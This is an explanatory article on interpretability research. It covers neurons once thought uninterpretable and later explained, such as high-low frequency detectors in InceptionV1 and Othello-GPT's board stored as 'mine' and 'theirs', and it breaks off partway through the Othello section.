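# Neurons and features first judged uninterpretable and later explained

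## What it means to call a neuron uninterpretable

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many small calculations. These calculations are not written by hand but set by training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are right. Training produces no description of what the network's parts do, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out. In much of this research, people study one neuron, which is one of the small calculations, and try to state in ordinary words what it responds to.

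Researchers who try to explain a neuron often succeed. Sometimes they find nothing they can put into words and call the neuron uninterpretable. In several cases, a later researcher has found a short description that fits. These reversals matter because a researcher can't tell a neuron that nobody has explained yet from one that has no explanation.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer of the network produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example in which the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

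(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

The function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a negative sum from the same inputs, so it outputs zero. In many image networks, a neuron repeats its calculation at every position in the picture, producing a map of activations. In a language model, it repeats the calculation for every word or piece of a word.

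Anyone who has the weights can compute a neuron's activation for any input, but the neuron may still lack a description in terms of features that is much shorter than the arithmetic. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. It may be represented by a single neuron or by a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Here, "unit" means any single thing somebody is trying to explain, whether a neuron, a direction, or one of the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to break activations into simpler parts).

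Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, allow a unit to be any function that gives one number for each input. An explanation, on their account, is an approximation of that function which a person can understand. A good one separates the inputs that produce a high activation from those that do not. (Some explanations describe a unit's effect on the output instead, and need different tests.)

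### How researchers read one

The easiest method is to run a large dataset through the network and collect the top examples, the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The top examples for each neuron showed curves at one orientation, and images that activated it moderately tended to show less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. But top examples can mislead. If most of them happened to be clock faces, a researcher might conclude that the neuron detects clocks and miss that it responds to curves.

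Image optimisation deals with part of that problem. The researcher starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the activation, rather than choosing among existing images. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 defined the target as the input x* that maximises the activation h(x) among all inputs of a fixed size, ‖x‖ = ρ. Without the limit on size, the procedure could raise the activation simply by inflating the pixel values. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so a clock's numerals would disappear if only its rim mattered. However, the method finds inputs that produce extreme activations, and researchers learn little from it about what produces moderate ones. It is also hard to apply to text, because there is no word halfway between two others.

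Researchers can also make their own test inputs. Olah and colleagues drew curves with chosen orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The curve neurons fired only near the expected orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated natural images, one curve neuron gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started.

The weights are another kind of evidence, because they show how the network builds a neuron and where its output goes. In InceptionV1, the incoming weights of a curve neuron are strongly positive for simpler curve detectors placed along the arc and negative for those at opposing angles. The outgoing weights lead to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

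An intervention is a change made to an activation inside the network to see how it affects the output. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier with a unit that responds to snow. Setting this one unit to zero cut the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures, researchers forced "door" units on at chosen places and extra doors appeared, though never in the sky. Results like these are evidence of whether the rest of the network uses the unit as its description suggests, which top examples alone cannot establish.

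### A report on a search

These methods produce pictures, snippets of text and numbers. Somebody then has to come up with a hypothesis about what the unit responds to or does that is clear enough to predict new cases. Calling a neuron uninterpretable means that people looked for such a hypothesis and didn't find one. How much this tells us about the neuron depends on how they searched.

Whether a neuron is called uninterpretable depends partly on how long a person has to look for an explanation. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of research at the AI company Anthropic, reports as its main result that the share of neurons for which a person could "quickly find" a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60% after the researchers changed the function that each neuron applies to its summed input. This measure is a sensible way to compare two networks but a poor way to count neurons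 without an explanation, because the other 40% include every neuron whose description would take an afternoon to find.

The available inputs also limit how well a neuron can be interpreted. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) describe units in image networks with logical formulas over a list of labelled concepts. For one unit, the usual search returned a formula that amounts to "a ball pit or a flower, but not in a dining room". Another formula, "a flower outside a dining room, or any ball pit", scored exactly the same. The two formulas differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, and no picture in the dataset has both labels. More study of the same pictures therefore could not show which formula fits the unit better, but an artificial picture of a ball pit in a dining room might.

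A neuron can also seem uninterpretable because the concepts available to describe it don't fit. An early automated method, which Feucht and Bau also describe, matched each neuron to whichever concept best overlapped the regions where the neuron fired. A neuron that responds to something outside the available concepts will score badly, even if its behaviour is orderly. The concepts can also be too coarse. Feucht and Bau report a suggestion by Wes Gurnee and coauthors that a small language model might have one feature for text in capitals, where a large model has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A test for "capitals" in the large model would find several neurons that each fit the description badly.

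A neuron can also seem uninterpretable because features correspond to combinations of neurons rather than to single ones. Suppose neuron A reads 2 and neuron B reads 1 when a picture contains grass, and A reads 1 and B reads 2 when it contains a wheel. Each neuron responds to both things, so neither has a simple description. But the combination 2A − B gives 3 for grass and 0 for a wheel, and 2B − A gives 0 for grass and 3 for a wheel. Each combination is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and each responds to only one of the two things. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, produces neurons with mixed responses on a larger scale. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be misaligned with neurons even when they don't outnumber them.

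Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made this general point in an October 2026 essay that thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata wrote that saying a neuron mixes unrelated meanings is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* summarizes his diagnosis as bad tools and a failure of imagination. To address the second, Cammarata asks how he would describe a neuron if he could not use groups of nouns. His list of reasons why a good explanation may be missing also includes superposition itself and faults in the network, such as poor learning, so "often" is the right word, though it does not specify how often.

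### Unfound hypotheses and opaque units

A definition of "uninterpretable" that does not depend on how long someone is willing to search for a description requires three choices in advance: the vocabulary V of words or concepts a description may use, its maximum length L, and the accuracy τ it must reach on inputs that were not used to write it. Let S(d) be the accuracy of a description d on those inputs.

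- An unfound hypothesis exists for a unit if some description d, within V and no longer than L, has S(d) ≥ τ, and nobody has yet proposed it.
- A unit is opaque, relative to V, L and τ, if every description within V and no longer than L has S(d) < τ.

Without the limit on length, no unit would count as uninterpretable, because the weights that lead up to a neuron describe it perfectly, though at enormous length. The vocabulary has to be fixed beforehand because otherwise someone could explain any unit by coining a new word for exactly the inputs that activate it.

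Accuracy needs more care than one might expect. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only for pets. In a dataset of six pictures, it fires for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Four candidate descriptions of the neuron score as follows.

| Description | Share of firing pictures that fit the description (recall) | Share of pictures fitting the description that make the neuron fire (precision) | Overlap |
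|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. A researcher who checks a description only against top examples is measuring recall, which gives "animal" and "pet" the same score for a neuron that fires on pets. Precision has the opposite bias and gives "pet" and "dog" the same score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores on 18 measures dropped when they deleted half the correct labels from a description, or when they added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones. Only five measures passed both tests, among them overlap and ordinary correlation.

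The choice of τ is a matter of judgement, so researchers who agree on every observation can still disagree about whether a neuron is interpretable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports one such dispute, in which Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. Raising τ, shrinking V or shortening L can increase the number of opaque units but never reduce it, so a percentage of "interpretable neurons" means little without all three.

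### Why a failed search proves so little

One good description is enough to show that a unit is interpretable, but showing that it is uninterpretable requires ruling out every description possible within a given vocabulary and length limit. For most vocabularies, nobody knows how to do that.

La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to identify the best description of a neuron within a restricted set of descriptions. Their largest vocabulary has 1,198 labelled concepts, and a description may join up to three of them with AND, OR and AND NOT, which gives billions of possible formulas. The usual procedure, beam search, extends only the five best partial formulas at each step, so it can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin instead calculate the highest overlap with the neuron's activations that each partial formula could still reach, and discard it only if that maximum is below a score that another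 formula is guaranteed to reach. The formula left at the end is therefore certain to be the best of those allowed.

A comparison with the true optimum showed that the usual beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in one image network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. In one example, beam search returned "a table or a sink, and white", with an overlap of 0.036, while the best formula, "a white table, or a sink", had an overlap of 0.040. By a convention in this line of work, a unit whose best score is under 0.04 counts as uninterpretable, so regrouping the same three concepts brought this unit up to the threshold.

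Most of the improvements are about that small. On the units where the searches disagreed, the average overlap in the first network rose from 0.073 to 0.077, so a better search changes the verdict only for units near the cut-off. An overlap of 0.04 is also a very weak fit by everyday standards. And La Rosa and Gilpin score each formula on the same images they use to find it, so the winning formula has not yet been shown to meet the condition about unseen inputs.

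Their method slows down badly on units that score below 0.04, because a great many formulas fit such units about equally poorly and the ceilings rule out few of those formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest falling back on beam search there, since the exact optimum for a meaningless unit doesn't interest them. But proving that such a unit is opaque requires the full search. Explanations in plain English can't be searched in full because the supply of words is open-ended, so a claim that a unit is opaque can be only as strong as the range of ideas people have tried.

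A longer search makes a researcher less likely to declare a unit opaque when a good description exists, but more likely to accept a description that fits by accident. Given enough candidate descriptions, one will fit a handful of top examples by luck, and a person with some imagination can find a common thread in almost any nine pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore insist on separate data for writing an explanation and for scoring it. Evidence from the weights or from interventions also helps, since there is no particular reason to expect a description made up to suit a few pictures to predict either.

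Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neurons seemed understandable, "even ones that initially seemed inscrutable", and that the mysterious ones usually had a simple explanation. They were drawing on thousands of hours of experience, and in the same essay they held that some neurons respond to things with nothing in common. Researchers have since revisited a number of units that they had first misread in different ways. They had thought some were unreadable and others merely surprising, and in one case they could read the information but had been looking for it in the wrong format.

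## High-low frequency detectors in image models

One group of neurons in InceptionV1 confused the people who first studied them, although they never reported giving up on explaining them. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) counted fifteen of these neurons in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through the network. They respond when one side of a small area of the image has fine texture and the other side is smooth or coarse.

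### Fine and coarse texture

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. In a 2026 announcement of a study of mice, the University of Göttingen described a high frequency as a dense pattern with fine details and a low frequency as a coarse pattern with larger, uniform areas. If one light stripe and one dark stripe together take up a tenth of a picture's width, the pattern repeats ten times across it, and if they fill the whole width, it repeats once. Real textures mix many frequencies, but gravel, knitted wool and printed text contain much more high-frequency detail than a clear sky or an out-of-focus wall.

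Two neighbouring patches of an image can differ in frequency but have the same average brightness, such as thin black and white stripes beside plain grey. A neuron that compares only average brightness will not respond to the line where the patches meet. A high-low frequency detector will respond if it is tuned to the line's direction and to having the stripes on that side.

### What the researchers first thought

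Schubert and colleagues introduced high-low frequency detectors by comparing them with curve detectors. Biologists had already found curve detectors in animal brains, and it is easy to guess how a network could build them from edges and why they would be useful. Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors "more surprising" because they would not have predicted such a feature, which they also called "somewhat unintuitive".

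Olah and colleagues had put it a little more strongly the year before, writing that these neurons had "initially confused" them but were "simple and elegant" in retrospect. "Initially confused" is the harshest first judgement of these neurons that either team published. The same essay also mentions neurons that at first seemed inscrutable, but that remark is about neurons in general. Neither team says how long the confusion lasted or which wrong descriptions people tried first, so we can learn little from this case about how often a verdict of "uninterpretable" turns out to be wrong.

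High-low frequency detectors are better evidence on a different worry that Schubert and colleagues raise, which is that people might be able to understand only the features they could have guessed beforehand. If so, researchers would explain the familiar parts of a network, miss everything else, and overestimate how much they understood.

### What activates the detectors

Schubert and colleagues began with optimised images. For every detector, the image had fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

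A single optimised image can hide a second trigger, because the procedure may settle on whichever pattern it reaches first. The researchers therefore also optimised several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another. In outline, the procedure looks for images x₁ to xₙ that maximise

h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ) + λ · D(x₁, …, xₙ)

where h is the neuron's activation, D measures how much the images differ, and λ sets how much weight the difference gets. For neuron 136 in mixed3a, the images varied in other ways but all of them kept the contrast between fine and coarse. Optimised images can expose a neuron with several triggers, as they did for one in a later layer that responds to both cats and cars, so their failure to turn up a second trigger here carries some weight. They are less good at finding weak triggers. Olah and colleagues conceded that even their much longer study of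 curve detectors could not exclude some rare or weakly activating input of another kind, and the same reservation applies to these neurons.

The images that activated neuron 136 most strongly came from ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs InceptionV1 was trained on. Many show something sharp and textured in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. These images also fit two simpler hypotheses, that the neuron responds to the edge of any object or that it responds to anything in focus in front of something out of focus.

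Other top examples count against both. One shows the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, two surfaces of the same object. Another shows watermark text, which lies over the whole photograph and doesn't mark the edge of an object. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the neurons often fire at object boundaries but are not boundary detectors, since a change of frequency is enough to activate them without a boundary.

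They then drew test images that contained only a fine pattern next to a coarse one, with no objects. They varied the pattern's orientation, and also the ratio between the two frequencies, because nobody knew in advance how large the difference had to be to trigger a detector. A plot of a neuron's response against such a variable is called a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience. Each detector responded clearly to only a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered the full 360 degrees.

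A family of high-low frequency detectors needs to cover all 360 degrees of orientation, while line detectors need to cover only 180 because a straight line looks the same after half a turn. Half a turn of a high-low pattern moves the fine texture to the opposite side. These neurons respond differently to the two versions, which shows that they don't respond to just any change of texture. Tuning curves also show how a neuron responds to inputs that only partly match the pattern it detects, which a collection of top examples doesn't show.

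### Two groups of inputs

All of this evidence concerns the images that activate the neurons, and the weights provide a separate check. Schubert and colleagues considered two ways a network could build a detector with a direction. It could combine earlier neurons that already have a direction, or it could take neurons that have none and weight them differently on different sides.

The researchers looked at the weights into one detector, neuron 110, from the previous layer, conv2d2. Most of the earlier neurons with strong weights fell into two groups. Neurons in one group raised the detector's activation when they fired on the left and lowered it when they fired on the right, and neurons in the other group did the reverse. The other detectors had the same two groups of inputs, each time in a different spatial arrangement. One group responds to generally fine textures and the other to generally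 coarse ones. This is consistent with each detector being built from neurons that have no preferred direction.

The researchers wanted to confirm that the groups were real and not just a convenient way of sorting the neurons by eye. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simpler lists multiplied together. The table here holds a weight W(c, d, p) for each earlier neuron c, each detector d and each position p. With two factors, the approximation is

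W(c, d, p) ≈ u₁(c) · s₁(d, p) + u₂(c) · s₂(d, p)

The list u₁ gives each earlier neuron's share of the first factor, and s₁ maps where that factor excites and inhibits each detector. Schubert and colleagues required the shares in u₁ and u₂ to be positive but let the values in the maps be positive or negative. Each factor is therefore a direction in the space of the earlier neurons' activations.

The evidence comes from what the two factors respond to, not from their number, since a factorisation returns as many factors as the researcher requests. An image optimised for one factor showed generic fine texture, and an image optimised for the other showed generic coarse texture. Schubert and colleagues then tested both factors on single-frequency patches, rotating them and varying the wavelength from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. One factor responded to high frequencies and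 the other to low ones, and rotation made little difference.

The two maps were nearly opposite, with one factor exciting a detector wherever the other inhibited it. A simplified detector shows why this works. Suppose the fine-texture factor is 1 for fine texture and 0 for coarse texture, and the coarse-texture factor is the reverse. The detector multiplies the fine-texture factor by +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and uses the opposite weights for the coarse-texture factor.

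| Left side | Right side | Fine-texture factor adds | Coarse-texture factor adds | Sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | coarse | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| coarse | fine | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| fine | fine | +1 − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coarse | coarse | 0 | −1 + 1 | 0 | 0 |

Uniform texture of either kind cancels out, and the reversed pattern gives a negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero. Rotating the map is enough to produce a detector for another direction. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights of several detectors side by side, with the same pattern rotated from one to the next. Schubert and colleagues noticed that the columns of weights resemble the 1-2-1 pattern in the Sobel filter, an old formula for finding edges in a picture. A high-low frequency detector is roughly an edge detector that responds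 to changes in the fineness of texture instead of brightness.

In InceptionV1, the connection between the two layers passes through an intermediate step with only a few neurons, and Schubert and colleagues warn that this step may be part of why the factors come out so cleanly. The fine-texture factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, so "fine texture" is not quite a complete description of it. This response may explain why those colours fill the fine side of the optimised images.

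An earlier neuron, number 181 in conv2d2, already responds to a contrast between textures. If the detector at neuron 70 of mixed3a got its direction from this neuron, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle. Schubert and colleagues found instead that the weights follow the pattern of the fine-texture factor. They suggest that neuron 181 may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies.

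### Where the output goes

The next layer, mixed3b, contains neurons that respond to the boundaries of objects. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in this layer by the strength of their connections to the high-low frequency detectors, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Of the top twenty neurons, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. The detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, divots, and line-like and curve-like shapes, and to a few for textures and patterns. The researchers call boundary detection by far the main use, although fewer than half of the top twenty neurons are involved in it.

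The arrangement of the weights is more persuasive than the count. Neuron 345 in mixed3b, which responds to vertical boundaries, has strong positive weights from detectors of a frequency change across a vertical line, whether the fine texture is on the left or on the right. A boundary detector should respond to both arrangements, because fine texture can be on either side of an object's outline. It is inside the outline when a feathered bird is in front of blurred leaves, and outside when a smooth cup is in front of a full bookshelf. Neuron 345 combines this signal with others, including ordinary edges, changes of colour and the ends of lines.

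High-low frequency detectors also have negative weights to neuron 314, which responds to a double boundary. They inhibit it at places and angles where the object should continue without a break, so a change of texture there lowers its activation.

One description fits the images that activate the detectors, the weights that build them and the neurons that receive their output. This is a much stricter standard than a good match to the images that activate the detectors most. The description also had to account for the two groups of inputs that every detector shares, and for later neurons that respond alike to opposite versions of the pattern. Olah and colleagues had proposed the same combination of checks as a general toolkit when they studied curve detectors, and they expected it to work on high-low frequency detectors with small changes.

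However, the checks are not fully independent. To read the wiring, a researcher has to know what the earlier and later neurons respond to, and the team had worked that out from the same kinds of pictures. This can introduce small errors, as Gorton (2024) shows in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and used them to break down neurons including number 376 in mixed3b, which Schubert and colleagues give as an example of an object boundary detector. The neuron responded more to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary feature and a feature for boundaries of fur. Both features are still about boundaries, so the account of the high-low frequency detectors still holds.

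Gorton found features in the curve detector family for orientations that no single neuron covers, so the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a may not be a complete family either. She did not examine those detectors.

Schubert and colleagues also report no interventions, such as switching the detectors off and measuring how much worse the boundary neurons performed, or rebuilding the detectors with weights set by hand, as the curve researchers had done. The weights show that the boundary neurons receive the signal, but it is still unknown how much the network's outputs depend on it.

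### The same neurons in other networks

Because a single network might contain an odd feature by accident, Schubert and colleagues looked for high-low frequency detectors in three other image networks with different designs. They found them at almost the same depth in each, measured as a layer's position divided by the total number of layers. The detectors appear at about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and at about 33% in InceptionV4, the same as in InceptionV1. They are individual neurons rather than combinations the researchers built to imitate the originals. The orientations differ somewhat between networks, but in each network they cover all 360 degrees.

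The wiring also recurs in other networks. The researchers repeated the factorisation in AlexNet, a version of ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, and each time found one factor for fine texture and one for coarse texture, with maps that nearly mirrored each other. The similar factors in networks without InceptionV1's narrow step also reduce the doubt about that step.

However, the networks all learned from photographs, which often have blurred backgrounds, and most learned from ImageNet. The researchers found some candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene images, but only for three directions. They accept that a network trained on artificial images might never develop the feature. Finding the detectors in several networks is therefore good evidence that they are a useful response to photographs, but weaker evidence that any system that can see would have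 them.

### Neurons in the mouse visual cortex

In 2020, some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors, first discovered in an artificial network, might later be found in a brain. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported something similar in mice, in the first area of the cortex that processes sight. Textbooks describe two main types of neuron there, as AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* explains. Simple cells respond to an edge between light and dark at an exact position, and complex cells respond to an edge at a certain angle wherever it falls within their part of the visual field.

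Ding and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained artificial networks, which they call digital twins, to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to any picture. On photographs not used in training, the predictions had a median noise-adjusted correlation of 0.71 with the real responses across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

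The researchers then used the model much as Schubert and colleagues had used InceptionV1. For each neuron, they optimised one image to produce the strongest possible response. From that image, they made twenty more that differed from one another as much as possible, but each still produced at least 85% of that response in the model. The next day they showed the images to the same neurons in the same mice. Over 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the single best image, so the model's predictions largely held.

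For many neurons, one part of the varied images showed nearly the same pattern every time, and the other part showed different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues tested this division by building new two-part images, along with others in which the texture filled the whole area. In live mice, the two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, and the images filled with texture produced 31%.

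In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the changing texture had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed pattern for about 77%, and a lower one for about 5%.

Ding and colleagues tested whether such neurons respond to the outlines of objects. They took photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked, and replaced the bird and the background with stripes of varying frequency and angle. They then used the model to find the image patch that would activate each neuron most. For 99.1% of neurons, that patch contained part of an outline. The stripes on its two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. In the same test, 83.3% of simulated simple cells responded most to stripes with no outline.

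The digital twin is itself an artificial image network, so it might have contributed a feature that such networks tend to learn. AZoLifeSciences quotes Alexander Ecker of the University of Göttingen, one of the researchers, as saying that the images "are not fantasies of our AI model", and the recordings from live mice support this for the two-part structure. Ding and colleagues also got similar images from a model with a different design. But the test with striped birds used only the model, so the figures about outlines are predictions.

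Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, and they cite Schubert and colleagues. Both kinds of neuron compare fine texture in one place with coarser content in another, and both respond at the edges of objects. In the mouse, however, the coarse side has to show a particular pattern in a particular place, while the fine side can show almost any piece of its texture. Schubert and colleagues describe no such difference between the sides. In addition, about a fifth of the mouse neurons responded most to a boundary with no difference in frequency.

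The match is even weaker in how the neurons are connected and how their output is used. Ding and colleagues used a detailed map of mouse brain tissue to study 706 connected pairs of neurons, and found that the receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation in its input than the sending neuron did. They did not look for separate high-frequency and low-frequency inputs or trace the output to neurons that detect objects. No one has shown the same structure in other species, and Ding and colleagues name primates as an important comparison. The mouse study therefore supports the idea that comparing frequencies is natural for a visual system, but it does not show that brains and image networks do it by the same steps.

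### A feature without a name

Schubert and colleagues explained the detectors by adapting existing tools: optimised images, top examples, tuning curves and matrix factorisation. People had previously lacked the right concept. Vision scientists had the term "spatial frequency" and photographers had "bokeh" for background blur, but nobody had a ready word for a change from fine to coarse texture in a particular direction. Somebody who described neuron 136 with nouns would have listed a microphone, a hummingbird, a laptop and a watermark, and might well have decided that the neuron responded to unrelated things. A short sentence using the words "fine", "coarse" and "side" is enough to describe it, but no search through a list of labelled objects, however long, would have produced a good description.

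## Othello-GPT: a board stored as mine and theirs

Othello-GPT is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Unlike the researchers who studied high-low frequency detectors, those who studied Othello-GPT had an obvious vocabulary, the colours of the discs, but it fitted the network's activations badly. They never thought the board was unreadable, and in their first paper they could read it with few errors, but they misjudged the format in which the network stores it.

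### A network trained only on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on each square.

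In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the input shows which squares are neighbours, which colour made a move, or that there is a board. The researchers trained one version on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship matches, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Most later work uses the version trained on random games.

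That version's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin on one of the four possible opening squares, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

### Reading the board with a probe

For each move in the list, a transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In Othello-GPT this vector has 512 numbers. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether they could recover the board from it, so they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from a network's activations.

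A linear probe for one square computes three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one each for black, white and empty, and picks the label with the largest sum. Each set of weights is a direction, so if the probe succeeds, the network has a direction for "black on this square". A nonlinear probe first computes a layer of weighted sums and applies ReLU to them, then computes the three final sums from the results. The extra step lets it combine features in ways a single weighted sum can't.

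The flexibility of a nonlinear probe is also a weakness, because the probe may compute the board itself from simpler information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this common worry about the Othello result. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training the same probes on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong at five of the eight layers.

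| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | trained on random games | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear | untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear | trained on random games | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

At layer 7, the nonlinear probe's error rate was 26.2% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. The linear probes' error rates never fell below 20%, and were only five to seven points lower on the trained network than on the untrained one. (Always answering "empty" is wrong about half the time.) The nonlinear probe's improvement means Othello-GPT must have learned to do most of the board tracking during training, though the comparison doesn't rule out that the probe does some of it.

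Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, then let the network finish its calculation. They had to repeat the edit at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc from earlier information. If the network uses the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board. The researchers counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. On two sets of 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.23 to 0.22 and from 1.76 to 0.18. One set contained boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have relied on memorized sequences there.

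When they edited with the linear probes instead, the results were worse than with no edit. They concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

Much of interpretability research assumes that networks store features as directions, and Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a write-up from March 2023, Nanda gave two possible explanations. Either the format was nonlinear, or the network stored simpler features as directions and the nonlinear probe computed the colours from them. Nanda leaned towards simpler features, but he counted the successful edits as moderate evidence for a nonlinear format. He later learned that Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had thought the format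 was nonlinear.

### Neurons that fired on every other move

Nanda began with the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version with a different final move, which turned one square, C0 (columns are numbered from zero), from a legal next move into an illegal one. He then copied activations from the original game into the altered one, a few at a time, to see which made the network treat C0 as legal again. Copying a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored 75% of the difference.

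To find out what this neuron responds to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games and collected the 30 moves, out of 3,000, that activated it most. Lists of moves are hard to compare by eye, so he looked at the boards these moves led to. Some had a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and others had the colors reversed. Within a game, the neuron tended to fire on every other move, which meant the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others.

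He then swapped the colours on every second move, so that the labels showed whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of its colour. The pattern became simple. In all the top examples, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. A few other neurons also looked much tidier with the new labels. He wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

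The attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one position in the list to another, had given an earlier hint. Some of them attended only to every second move. Nanda saw this at the time but didn't realise what it meant.

He decided to train two new probes, one on black's turns and one on white's, before examining more neurons. Both were nearly perfect. He got his main results in about 20 hours of work.

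### Why a linear probe could not find black

Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, who follow the same rules. A legal move stays legal if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, because legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A network that stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs" can therefore use one set of rules for both players.

For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Then s × t is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

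| Player to move | Disc | s | t | s × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| black | white | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| white | black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| white | white | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the network has a direction for s but none for the product. A linear probe that reads only s gets +1 in the first row and +1 in the last, although one disc is black and the other white. It doesn't help if the network also has a direction for t. The probe would need weights w and v and a constant c such that ws + vt + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two rows with black discs require

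w + v + c > 0 and −w − v + c > 0

and adding these gives c > 0. The two rows with white discs require

−w + v + c < 0 and w − v + c < 0

and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

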